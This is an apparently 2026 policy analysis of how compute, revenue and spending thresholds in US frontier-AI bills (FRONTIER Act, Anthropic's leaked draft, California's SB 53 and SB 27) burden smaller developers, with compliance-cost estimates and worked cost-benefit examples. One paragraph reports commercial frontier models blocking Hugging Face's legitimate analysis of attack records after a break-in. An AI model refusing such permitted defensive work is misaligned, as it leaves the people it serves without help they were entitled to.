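| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | 10^25 FLOP | Any developer above the compute threshold | Probably developers with more than $500 million in revenue |

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and shows that it followed them closely, except that even the lighter duties applied only to companies above a revenue threshold. The company in the earlier example, with $2 billion from investors but only $20 million in sales, has light duties under SB 53 but would have had none under the draft.

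A developer just above $50 million in revenue would have faced large penalties in theory. Each day of a violation carried a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a company with $60 million in annual revenue could have owed a full year's revenue after two months. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but investors might still worry about it.

In July the two sponsors turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomes this change because the June draft would have let a rich laboratory without revenue train frontier models without any obligations. Large developers would also have to register,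 publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. A licensed outside organisation would have to continually assess "very large" developers, the roughly five companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

As the essay describes the tests, FRONTIER would shift the fuller duties from developers with high revenue to developers with high AI spending. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years would have had the fuller duties under the June draft, but would have only the lighter ones under FRONTIER. The reverse is true of a developer with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years. The second developer may be unprofitable, but an audit costing an illustrative $1 million would equal only 0.25% of the $400 million a year it spends on AI.

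*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. Because the bill adds up the whole company's spending, it addresses Appenzeller and Perault's complaint that regulators can't easily attribute costs to one model. Oddly, spending on safety testing brings a company closer to the fuller duties, but few companies would cut their testing for that reason, since its cost is a small part of $1 billion.

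FRONTIER was the main AI safety bill before Congress in October, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. A shorter statement, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the rules should apply "only" to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that meet the revenue or spending test. Those companies would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report every six months, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. An agency would review the definition of a covered developer at least once a year.

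The framework also suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may make sense later, as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. Such a threshold could cause the same trouble for efficient start-ups as the performance clause in the early text of SB 1047, unless the revenue and spending tests stayed in place.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the leaked draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But the draft differs from the framework in who it would cover. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft has two tiers and a revenue test of $500 million. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above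 10^25 FLOP would count as a "frontier developer". The revenue test presumably marks the upper tier, as it does in California.

The draft has no sponsor or bill number, and its title was still undecided as of the last edit on 29 September. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

### The exchange between Sacks and McCandlish

Sacks responded to the leak on 17 October in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation, Sacks renewed his criticism. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports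 his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP needed to train leading models, and that the richest laboratories could absorb the costs of the rules more easily than smaller ones.

McCandlish answered in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A threshold at that level would therefore miss powerful models. He added that the lower threshold of 10^25 would probably burden Anthropic most.

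Both men have something to gain. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that profits when its start-ups grow, and cheaper regulation helps them. He also regularly criticizes Anthropic. In July, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said the company "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models made in China. McCandlish co-founded Anthropic and benefits if it does well. Rules could help the company by slowing its rivals or making customers trust it more.

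Sacks's figure for the frontier is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. But a model trained with a hundredth of the frontier's compute can still be powerful. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a start-up using the same amount in late 2026 would have almost four more years of research to draw on. At Epoch AI's central estimate of algorithmic progress, the start-up's model would match one trained with about 10^27 FLOP using the methods of early 2023. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the equivalent would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

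McCandlish's claim about the Claude models is harder to check, because Anthropic doesn't publish their training compute. Epoch AI tentatively put Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, but the claim is still believable. A company's releases in any year tend to include several smaller, cheaper models, so "most" could be true even if Anthropic's best model was far above 10^26. Anthropic could publish a list of the models with their compute without waiting for a law, and the list would show how many of the ones below 10^26 were dangerous enough to need testing.

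If the claim is right, it is a good reason to extend the rules to Anthropic's smaller models, but lawmakers could do that without lowering the threshold for everyone. They could keep it at 10^26 FLOP and extend the duties to a covered company's smaller models, as SB 53's July 2025 text did. Start-ups would stay exempt, but so would a rich developer whose largest model fell between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's framework would cover that developer.

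### A fine-tuner, a start-up and a large laboratory

The ten-person company that spends $3,400 fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B for hospitals should be exempt under all four proposals, though the leaked draft leaves some doubt. According to Rijo, later fine-tuning and other significant changes would count towards a model's total, along with the compute its first developer used. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the company's version would be above the threshold even though Meta did almost all of the training. Lawyers could then dispute whether the company had "trained" a frontier model.

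SB 53 avoids this problem by counting only the compute a developer has used itself. Without a similar limit, the draft's definition could make Sacks's prediction come true quickly, because many more start-ups adapt large models than train their own. In July he cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both further trained Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on their own data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run fell just short of 10^25 FLOP, so a company could push that model over the threshold with about $420,000 of fine-tuning. One sentence in the bill could prevent this. Anthropic's framework wouldn't need that sentence, because its revenue and spending tests would exempt these companies.

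A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP spends about $28 million on computation. It would be exempt under the June draft and FRONTIER because it uses only a fifth of the compute at which they apply. It would also be exempt under Anthropic's framework unless it had $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion a year on research, about 36 times what it spends on computation.

Under the leaked draft, the start-up would be in the lower tier, and its costs would depend on that tier's duties. If they were like SB 53's lighter duties, they might cost $15,000, or about 0.05% of the computing bill. The draft also requires outside evaluations every 180 days. If these applied to the lower tier and cost an illustrative $500,000 each, they would add $1 million a year, or 3.6% of the computing bill. In three years, when the same computation might cost $8 million, that share would be 12%. Sacks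 would have a serious objection in that case, but not if the duties cost only $15,000.

His word "eventually" also makes sense for duties that depend on compute alone. If chips keep improving at Epoch AI's rate, training with 10^25 FLOP will cost about $240,000 in ten years, which many start-ups could afford. But many of them would have no reason to train a model from scratch, so "most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's framework don't become easier to meet as chips improve, and Anthropic would raise the revenue figure with inflation.

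A large laboratory with billions in revenue might have trained one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and several others with about 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 covers only the first, so McCandlish is right that it can leave out most of a leading company's models. Under Anthropic's framework, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would add less paperwork than the number of newly covered models suggests. A covered developer would have to publish a detailed document only when a new model was materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the four risk areas, or had weaker safeguards. A cheaper model that was less capable than the flagship would usually not need one. The six-monthly risk report would cover every model the company offered to outsiders, whatever its size.

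The biggest change for this laboratory would be having to report serious incidents involving its smaller models. That requirement could close the gap in SB 53 that Anthropic's recent incidents revealed.

McCandlish's remark that the lower threshold would fall hardest on Anthropic could be true of the number of models that would gain new duties, but it is unlikely to be true of cost relative to size. If the new rules cost Anthropic $20 million a year, that would be about 0.05% of its computing bill, which now runs at almost $10 billion a quarter. A start-up with $50 million that had to pay $1 million would lose 2% of its money, a share 40 times larger. McCandlish and Sacks can therefore both be right about who is hit hardest, if the rules cover the start-up at all.

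### The argument that thresholds protect incumbents

More broadly, Sacks argues that regulation can protect companies that are already large. Even when every company pays the same, a large developer benefits if the customers it wins from weakened rivals are worth more than its own compliance costs. This requires the rule to apply to the rivals and cost them enough to change what they build or when they release it.

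Outside evaluation is the duty most likely to hold back smaller developers. Anthropic concedes in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but the framework would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's passage. If only a few organisations can do the work, the largest laboratories may hire them first. A smaller rival may then have to delay a model, which could cost it far more than the evaluator's fee.

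Licensing would probably make the shortage worse at first. FRONTIER requires evaluators to have a licence, while the leaked draft lets them certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators under the draft to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price. Such audits would suit a start-up's budget, but the public would learn little from them. Lawmakers could keep the licences and pay part of the audit fee for smaller developers. The framework already proposes government funding for evaluators, although its aim is to keep them independent of the companies they examine.

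Losing smaller competitors could also make people less safe. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports that commercial frontier models blocked this work. Hugging Face finished it within hours using GLM 5.2, an open model from China's Zhipu that it could run without sending its data to anyone else. Zhipu is one of the mid-sized laboratories on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Rules that led developers like it to publish less would leave defenders with fewer tools. Open models also help attackers, so this is more a reason to keep compliance costs low than to exempt such models from testing.

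Anthropic's framework exempts nearly all start-ups, which is evidence against the idea that the company wants to burden them. The framework does cover richer challengers. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year and has almost no revenue would have all of the duties under Anthropic's framework, only the lighter ones under FRONTIER, and none under the June draft from Congress. Such a company threatens Anthropic's business much more than a ten-person start-up does. Still, if the duties cost it $10 million a year, that would be about 0.7% of its spending, which is too little to keep it out of the market.

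Safety advocates say the leaked draft serves Anthropic in a different way. Hashim argues that it is weaker than FRONTIER and makes dangerous models hard to block, and attributes this to the company's business interests. The two accusations are compatible, since a large company might like rules that require little of it and also apply to its competitors. But such rules would also cost competitors little, so they would not do much to hold them back.

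Internal documents showing that Anthropic expected the rules to slow its rivals would be the best evidence about its motives. Its next draft will also provide evidence. Anthropic could apply the framework's revenue and spending tests to the lower tier, or at least limit that tier to duties that cost a few thousand dollars. If it still imposed expensive duties on developers with little revenue after Sacks pointed out the problem, his suspicion would look much more reasonable.

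Such a law could do harm even if it were well intended. Mid-sized laboratories produced 18% of the models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025. If that share fell after a law took effect, the fall would be weak evidence that the law was responsible, because the rising cost of keeping up with the frontier would push small laboratories out anyway. The evidence would be stronger if their output fell just above the threshold but held steady just below it, or if laboratories with the same budgets did better where no such law applied. Contracts and emails showing that a finished model had waited months for an evaluator would be stronger still. None of this evidence can exist yet for the federal proposals, because Congress hasn't passed any of them.

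### SB 27's spending test

California legislators introduced Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), which has a similar threshold, on 7 December 2026. The bill combines a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with more than $1 billion of research spending, so a start-up that crosses the compute threshold stays exempt until it spends as much as a very large company. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the bill two days after its introduction, in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, but said it still needed a lot of work.

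The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued for this kind of test. It proposed that duties should depend more on the company than on any one model, and suggested yearly spending on AI research or compute as a trigger. For a developer that is rich but has few customers, a spending test works better than a revenue test like SB 53's because it would apply sooner, while the company was still building its first large model.

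The two halves of SB 27's test also work well together. By Appenzeller and Perault's estimate, a company that spends $1 billion on one model might spend only a tenth of that on the final run. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would use about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would miss the company, although it could easily afford to comply. A threshold of 10^25 excludes few companies with that much money to spend on large models, and mainly leaves out firms that spend heavily on AI research without training large models, such as a carmaker working on self-driving software.

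Spending is an imperfect measure too. A company spending close to $1 billion on research could classify some of it as product development, unless the law defined research as broadly as FRONTIER does. The test would also exempt a profitable developer with $600 million in revenue that spent only $300 million on research, even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 already imposes its fuller duties on that developer, so the exemption would matter only if SB 27's test replaced SB 53's.

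Mid-sized laboratories could be either covered or exempt. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, enough to spend $1 billion on research within a year. If it did, SB 27 could apply to Mistral Large 4, which a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably exempt. The start-up with $50 million would need 20 times as much money before the bill applied to it.

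## How the cost to smaller developers can be weighed against transparency

Exempting a smaller developer saves it money, but the public learns less about its models. Covering the developer is worthwhile if the information is worth more than the cost of compliance plus the value of any innovation the duties prevent. At a cost of $1 million per model, full testing duties for a start-up would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The required benefit would be several times larger if half of start-ups responded by training smaller models. It could be far smaller if developers only had to publish basic facts and report incidents.

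### What belongs on each side

The most obvious cost is paying staff, lawyers and outside evaluators for the time they spend on compliance. Only the work that the law adds should count, because many developers would test their models and write some of the documents anyway. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, argues that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so sharing it costs them little. That is probably truer of a large company such as OpenAI than of a start-up without a safety team.

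*SB 53 FAQs*, an essay on an earlier version of California's bill, points out that each overlapping law also adds little cost. But it adds little benefit too, since a second copy of the same safety plan gives the public no new information. Illinois's law adds more of both because, according to CSIS, it requires outside evaluation.

Innovation is lost when a threshold leads developers to train smaller models, or to train them later or not at all. Developers' lost profit may understate this loss. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests that competition may leave most of the economic value of advanced AI with its users rather than its developers.

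If a start-up gives up, customers may also pay more or have fewer models to choose from. For this reason, CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* counts the automatic exemption of smaller developers as an advantage of compute thresholds. However, some of the start-up's lost sales go to its rivals, so the harm to the economy is smaller than the start-up's losses.

Transparency lets regulators find out which developers test badly or protect their models poorly. Customers can choose a model without repeating all the tests themselves, and researchers can compare developers' methods. Incident reports may give other companies time to fix a weakness they share. These reports are cheap for developers, who write one only when something goes wrong, but the government has to pay people to read them.

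Information can also improve later laws. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm. Reports from a few smaller developers would show whether the duties suit companies of their size, but the tenth such report would add much less than the first.

The benefit of extending the law to one more developer depends on how risky its models are and how much the public already knows about them. If a start-up releases an open model that is no more capable than several others, covering it adds little, since anyone can download the model and test it. Outsiders still can't see how the start-up protected the model before release or what its own tests found. Covering a small company with a model that is unusually good at hacking could be worth more than covering a large one that already publishes its safety tests.

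### Published estimates of the cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for advanced models. The non-profit, which wanted stricter rules, used salaries, expert interviews and prices from other regulated industries to estimate the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements.

Most American estimates of compliance work are in hours. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers under the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule. The article also includes a dollar estimate from Peko Wan, who runs the payments company Pundi X. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, applied a similar method to the RAISE Act as it stood before passage.

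| Who made the estimate | Duties | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Draft EU duties, including testing | €824,000 per model at 10^24 FLOP, €981,000 at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26 |
| Commerce Department | Quarterly reports to the government | 333 hours a year per company, if 15 companies report |
| Peko Wan | Quarterly reports to the government | $570,000 to $815,500 a year |
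| Rinehart, using chatbots | Quarterly reports to the government | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
| Rinehart, using chatbots | Early text of the RAISE Act | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |

The Future Society estimates that the cost is nearly fixed, rising by only about 70% when training compute rises a hundredfold. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the estimate assumes that three legal and operations staff and two researchers work on internal tests for four months. It adds €138,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documents and quality control.

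The Future Society calls these costs negligible, at 1.34% of the investment in a model at 10^24 FLOP, 0.42% at 10^25 and 0.07% at 10^26. But its investment figures include the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for other models, and a year's wages for half of OpenAI's 2022 staff, whatever the model's size. A developer that rents its chips spends far less. Its cost estimate for 10^25 FLOP was just over $1 million at the exchange rate of the time, or about 8% of a $14 million computing bill. At 10^24 FLOP, the cost would equal nearly two-thirds of the computing bill, yet The Future Society recommended stricter duties at that level.

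The rental price of one training run understates a start-up's costs because it leaves out salaries and experiments, while the purchase price of a chip cluster overstates them because the cluster is also used for years of other work. A start-up that has to rent chips for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP commits about $66 million, and $1 million is 1.5% of that.

The estimated cost of the duties themselves could also be too high, because it uses San Francisco salaries and a draft stricter than the final law, and assumes that the model fails its first outside evaluation. It could be too low for a start-up without a team that tries to make its models misbehave, because it assumes that every company already has one.

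Rinehart concludes that official estimates tend to be too low, but the evidence for this is weak for the Commerce rule. ChatGPT's estimate was below the department's 333 hours, Grok's was slightly above, and only Claude's, at 1,140 hours, was much higher. At an illustrative $150 an hour, the chatbots' estimates range from $42,000 to $171,000. Wan's estimate is several times higher, but Rinehart gives no method for it, and Pundi X isn't known for training large models.

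Official estimates deserve some suspicion. Rinehart cites a 2018 GAO review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. None of the estimates in the table is based on what covered developers actually spent.

Critics sometimes quote higher figures for the AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had rules for general-purpose models. These figures are useful to a company that sells hiring software, but they do not measure the cost of a compute threshold.

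### A worked example

Suppose full duties cost $1 million per model, close to The Future Society's estimate for 10^25 FLOP. If developers don't change their plans, the information has to be worth at least $1 million to justify the duties, whether the training run costs $14 million or $139 million. But the duties add 7% to the cost of the smaller run and only 0.7% to the larger one, so the smaller developer is more likely to avoid them by training a smaller model.

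Let C be the cost of compliance, V the value of the information and testing, p the chance that the developer trains a smaller model instead, and L the loss to society if it does. A developer that avoids the duties pays nothing for compliance and reveals nothing. Covering it breaks even when (1 − p) × (V − C) = p × L, so the information must be worth at least:

V = C + L × p ÷ (1 − p)

L has a rough upper limit. A developer interested only in profit would give up the larger model only if it expected to lose less than the $1 million cost of compliance. If we assume for illustration that users gain four dollars for each dollar the developer earns, the total loss is at most $5 million. This fits the French evidence, where the patents that firms gave up were mostly less important ones.

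The table uses that $5 million. In the last column, the whole benefit is assumed to come from preventing a catastrophe that costs $1 billion, the damage figure CSIS finds in American bills.

| Chance that the developer trains a smaller model | Value the information must have | Required cut in the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | $1.6 million | 0.16 percentage points |
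| 50% | $6 million | 0.6 percentage points |
| 90% | $46 million | 4.6 percentage points |

If a developer were certain to avoid the duties, the information they require could not justify them, because the developer would never produce it. The loss could also exceed $5 million for a start-up that has a promising model but can't raise another $1 million, or that fears a long delay more than the expense.

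Whether a cut of 0.1 percentage points is realistic depends on how risky the model is. If it had a 1% chance of contributing to such a catastrophe, the duties would have to prevent a tenth of that risk, which seems possible for serious testing. If the chance were 0.01%, removing the risk entirely would be worth only $100,000, so duties costing $1 million would not be worth it. Duties costing $15,000, like SB 53's lighter ones, would need to prevent only 15% of the risk to justify their cost.

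When a model is very risky, society may benefit if its developer trains a smaller one to stay below the threshold. A 1% chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected harm of $10 million, twice the $5 million that society loses when the developer trains the smaller model. This comparison assumes that the smaller model is much safer and that nobody else releases something just as dangerous. Avoiding the threshold is therefore most harmful when the model is fairly safe, which is also when the information the developer would have disclosed is worth least.

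Transparency can save customers money on testing as well as help prevent catastrophes. If a developer's documents saved each of 200 business customers $5,000 of testing, the total saving would be $1 million. For a start-up with ten customers, it would be $50,000. Large developers have more customers, so the same document usually does more good when it comes from them.

This calculation can't settle the matter, because nobody can measure the risk of a new model precisely enough. It still shows that critics need evidence that start-ups would give up valuable models, and that defenders need evidence that the duties would reduce a risk the start-ups' models actually pose.

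### The California Report on thresholds

The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, addresses how to identify developers whose models are risky enough to regulate, and compares four things a threshold could measure. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the report's three leaders. The final version came out in June 2025, before SB 53 was finalized.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Main problem |
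|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Is a poor guide to risk and needs frequent updates |
| The model itself | Results on hacking tests | Depends on tests that experts may not trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | May be unknown, especially for open models |

The options can be compared by when a developer can know the result, how easy the result is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does best on timing, which helps a start-up because it can know early enough to raise money for compliance before it commits to a large training run.

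Outside checks matter because a company left to decide for itself whether a law applies may conclude that it is exempt. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule under which few companies reported anything. Outsiders may be able to confirm how much compute a developer used for training, but they usually can't confirm how much data it used.

The usual recommendation is to choose a measure that matches the law's purpose. Lawmakers who want to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue, and those worried about misuse could rely on tests for dangerous abilities. This is sensible, but most of the laws in this dispute have both aims. Bommasani and colleagues warn against ordinary measures of company size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have few employees relative to their influence, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting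 with AI.

They advise against using compute alone and say it may work best as a first filter. They also want lawmakers to be able to update the threshold or replace compute with another measure. SB 53 follows the first recommendation by adding a revenue threshold. It follows the second weakly, since the state's yearly review can only recommend changes to the legislature.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. They disagreed about whether compute thresholds were necessary, but everyone who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws.

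### Thresholds that rise and duties that grow

Raising the threshold over time would keep smaller developers exempt as computation gets cheaper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assumes a threshold that rises so that it covers only a few systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests doing this by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one.

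Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so that threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, or about $70 million of computation. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the threshold would reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in three years. A run of that size would then cost about $2.5 billion, even after the expected fall in prices, so very few smaller developers would ever have duties.

A model does not become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one, yet after three years a developer could use 12 times as much compute as Grok 4 without having to report anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month threshold instead of a fixed amount of compute, but acknowledges that time-based thresholds also have problems.

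Raising the EU's threshold more slowly would be safer. The Commission would have to raise it to only 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP over three years to keep the price of reaching it at $14 million. A duty that costs $1 million to meet would then stay at 7% of the computing bill, instead of growing to 24% under an unchanged threshold. The public would still lose information about some increasingly capable models, since training methods keep improving.

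Lawmakers could also scale duties with the size of the developer, as SB 53 does in two steps. If they aimed to keep compliance costs at 0.5% of the computing bill, a developer training a model with 10^25 FLOP would spend about $70,000 on compliance, and one using 10^26 FLOP would spend about $700,000. That would remove most of the disadvantage to smaller developers, and even fairly small benefits could justify the cheaper duties.

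However, $70,000 would pay for little testing. It might cover a description of the model and an incident-reporting procedure, but not the five-person team in The Future Society's estimate. If a small developer didn't realise its model was dangerous, requiring it to publish what it knew would not reveal the danger. Costs that rise with size also discourage growth, and this effect accounted for most of the estimated loss of innovation in France. A charge of 0.5% is probably too small to affect growth much, but a higher one could.

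### Compute as a filter and tests of capability

Using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, could lower costs considerably. Suppose every model above 10^25 FLOP had a $150,000 evaluation, and only the one in five that showed dangerous abilities took on another $850,000 of duties. The average cost per model would be $320,000, compared with $1 million if every model took on all the duties, and most of the spending would go on the models that showed dangerous abilities.

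A cheap evaluation may miss dangerous abilities, though. Heim and Koessler note that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They want evaluators to apply these improvements to the models they test, which makes testing slower and more expensive. Even a good test may become outdated if someone later improves the model. Heim and Koessler propose repeating the tests periodically rather than for every minor version, which keeps costs down but leaves gaps between tests.

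Some critics would drop compute thresholds and define covered models by what they can do. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls duties on fairly harmless models a "compliance tax" and wants a federal agency to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would match duties to risk more closely than a compute threshold does.

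Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a model's dangerous properties triggered the law's requirements, developers would have reason not to investigate or disclose them. The public would then lose the information that the law was supposed to produce. Requiring all developers to test for these properties would solve that problem, but it would bring back the cost to small developers that compute thresholds avoid.

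### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending test like SB 27's, but without a compute threshold. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to this year. A duty that cost $1 million to meet would be at most 0.1% of such a company's research spending, so the company would have almost no reason to cut that spending to avoid the duty. Nearly all start-ups would be exempt, and they would not have to count training compute.

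They argue that this would also produce better information about large developers. Some serious risks come from how a company works, such as poor protection of its research secrets or a failure to notice sabotage by an employee. Others come from using many small models together, even if none exceeds a compute threshold. A covered company could report regularly on everything it was training or using, so nobody would have to decide when an altered model counted as new.

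Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that states could count training compute differently, for example when a model keeps learning after release. States might then disagree about whether the same model was above 10^26 FLOP. A large company could hire lawyers to argue about the count, but a smaller one might train with less compute to be sure of staying below the threshold.

A company could try to get around a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are near the frontier that such tricks would be obvious.

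They find it harder to answer the objection that a smaller company may build something very dangerous. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate risky models behind the frontier. Mistral Large 4 could be such a model, because it has strong hacking skills but Mistral may well have spent less than $1 billion on research in the year before its release.

A combined rule could cover some of that gap. Companies spending over $1 billion would have the full duties, and any other developer above 10^25 FLOP would have only the duties that cost $15,000. Regulators could order an evaluation if an incident or a public test gave them reason to worry. Without such an order, the start-up that spends $44 million on training would pay about 0.03% of its computing bill. But this power would bring back some of the uncertainty that a fixed threshold removes, and investors might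 worry about how regulators would use it.

The government could pay for the evaluations, which would not lower their total cost but would give developers less reason to stay below the threshold. Mid-sized laboratories might have released roughly 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and evaluating all of them at $150,000 each would cost about $4.5 million. Money alone would not create enough qualified evaluators, so a start-up might still have to wait for one.
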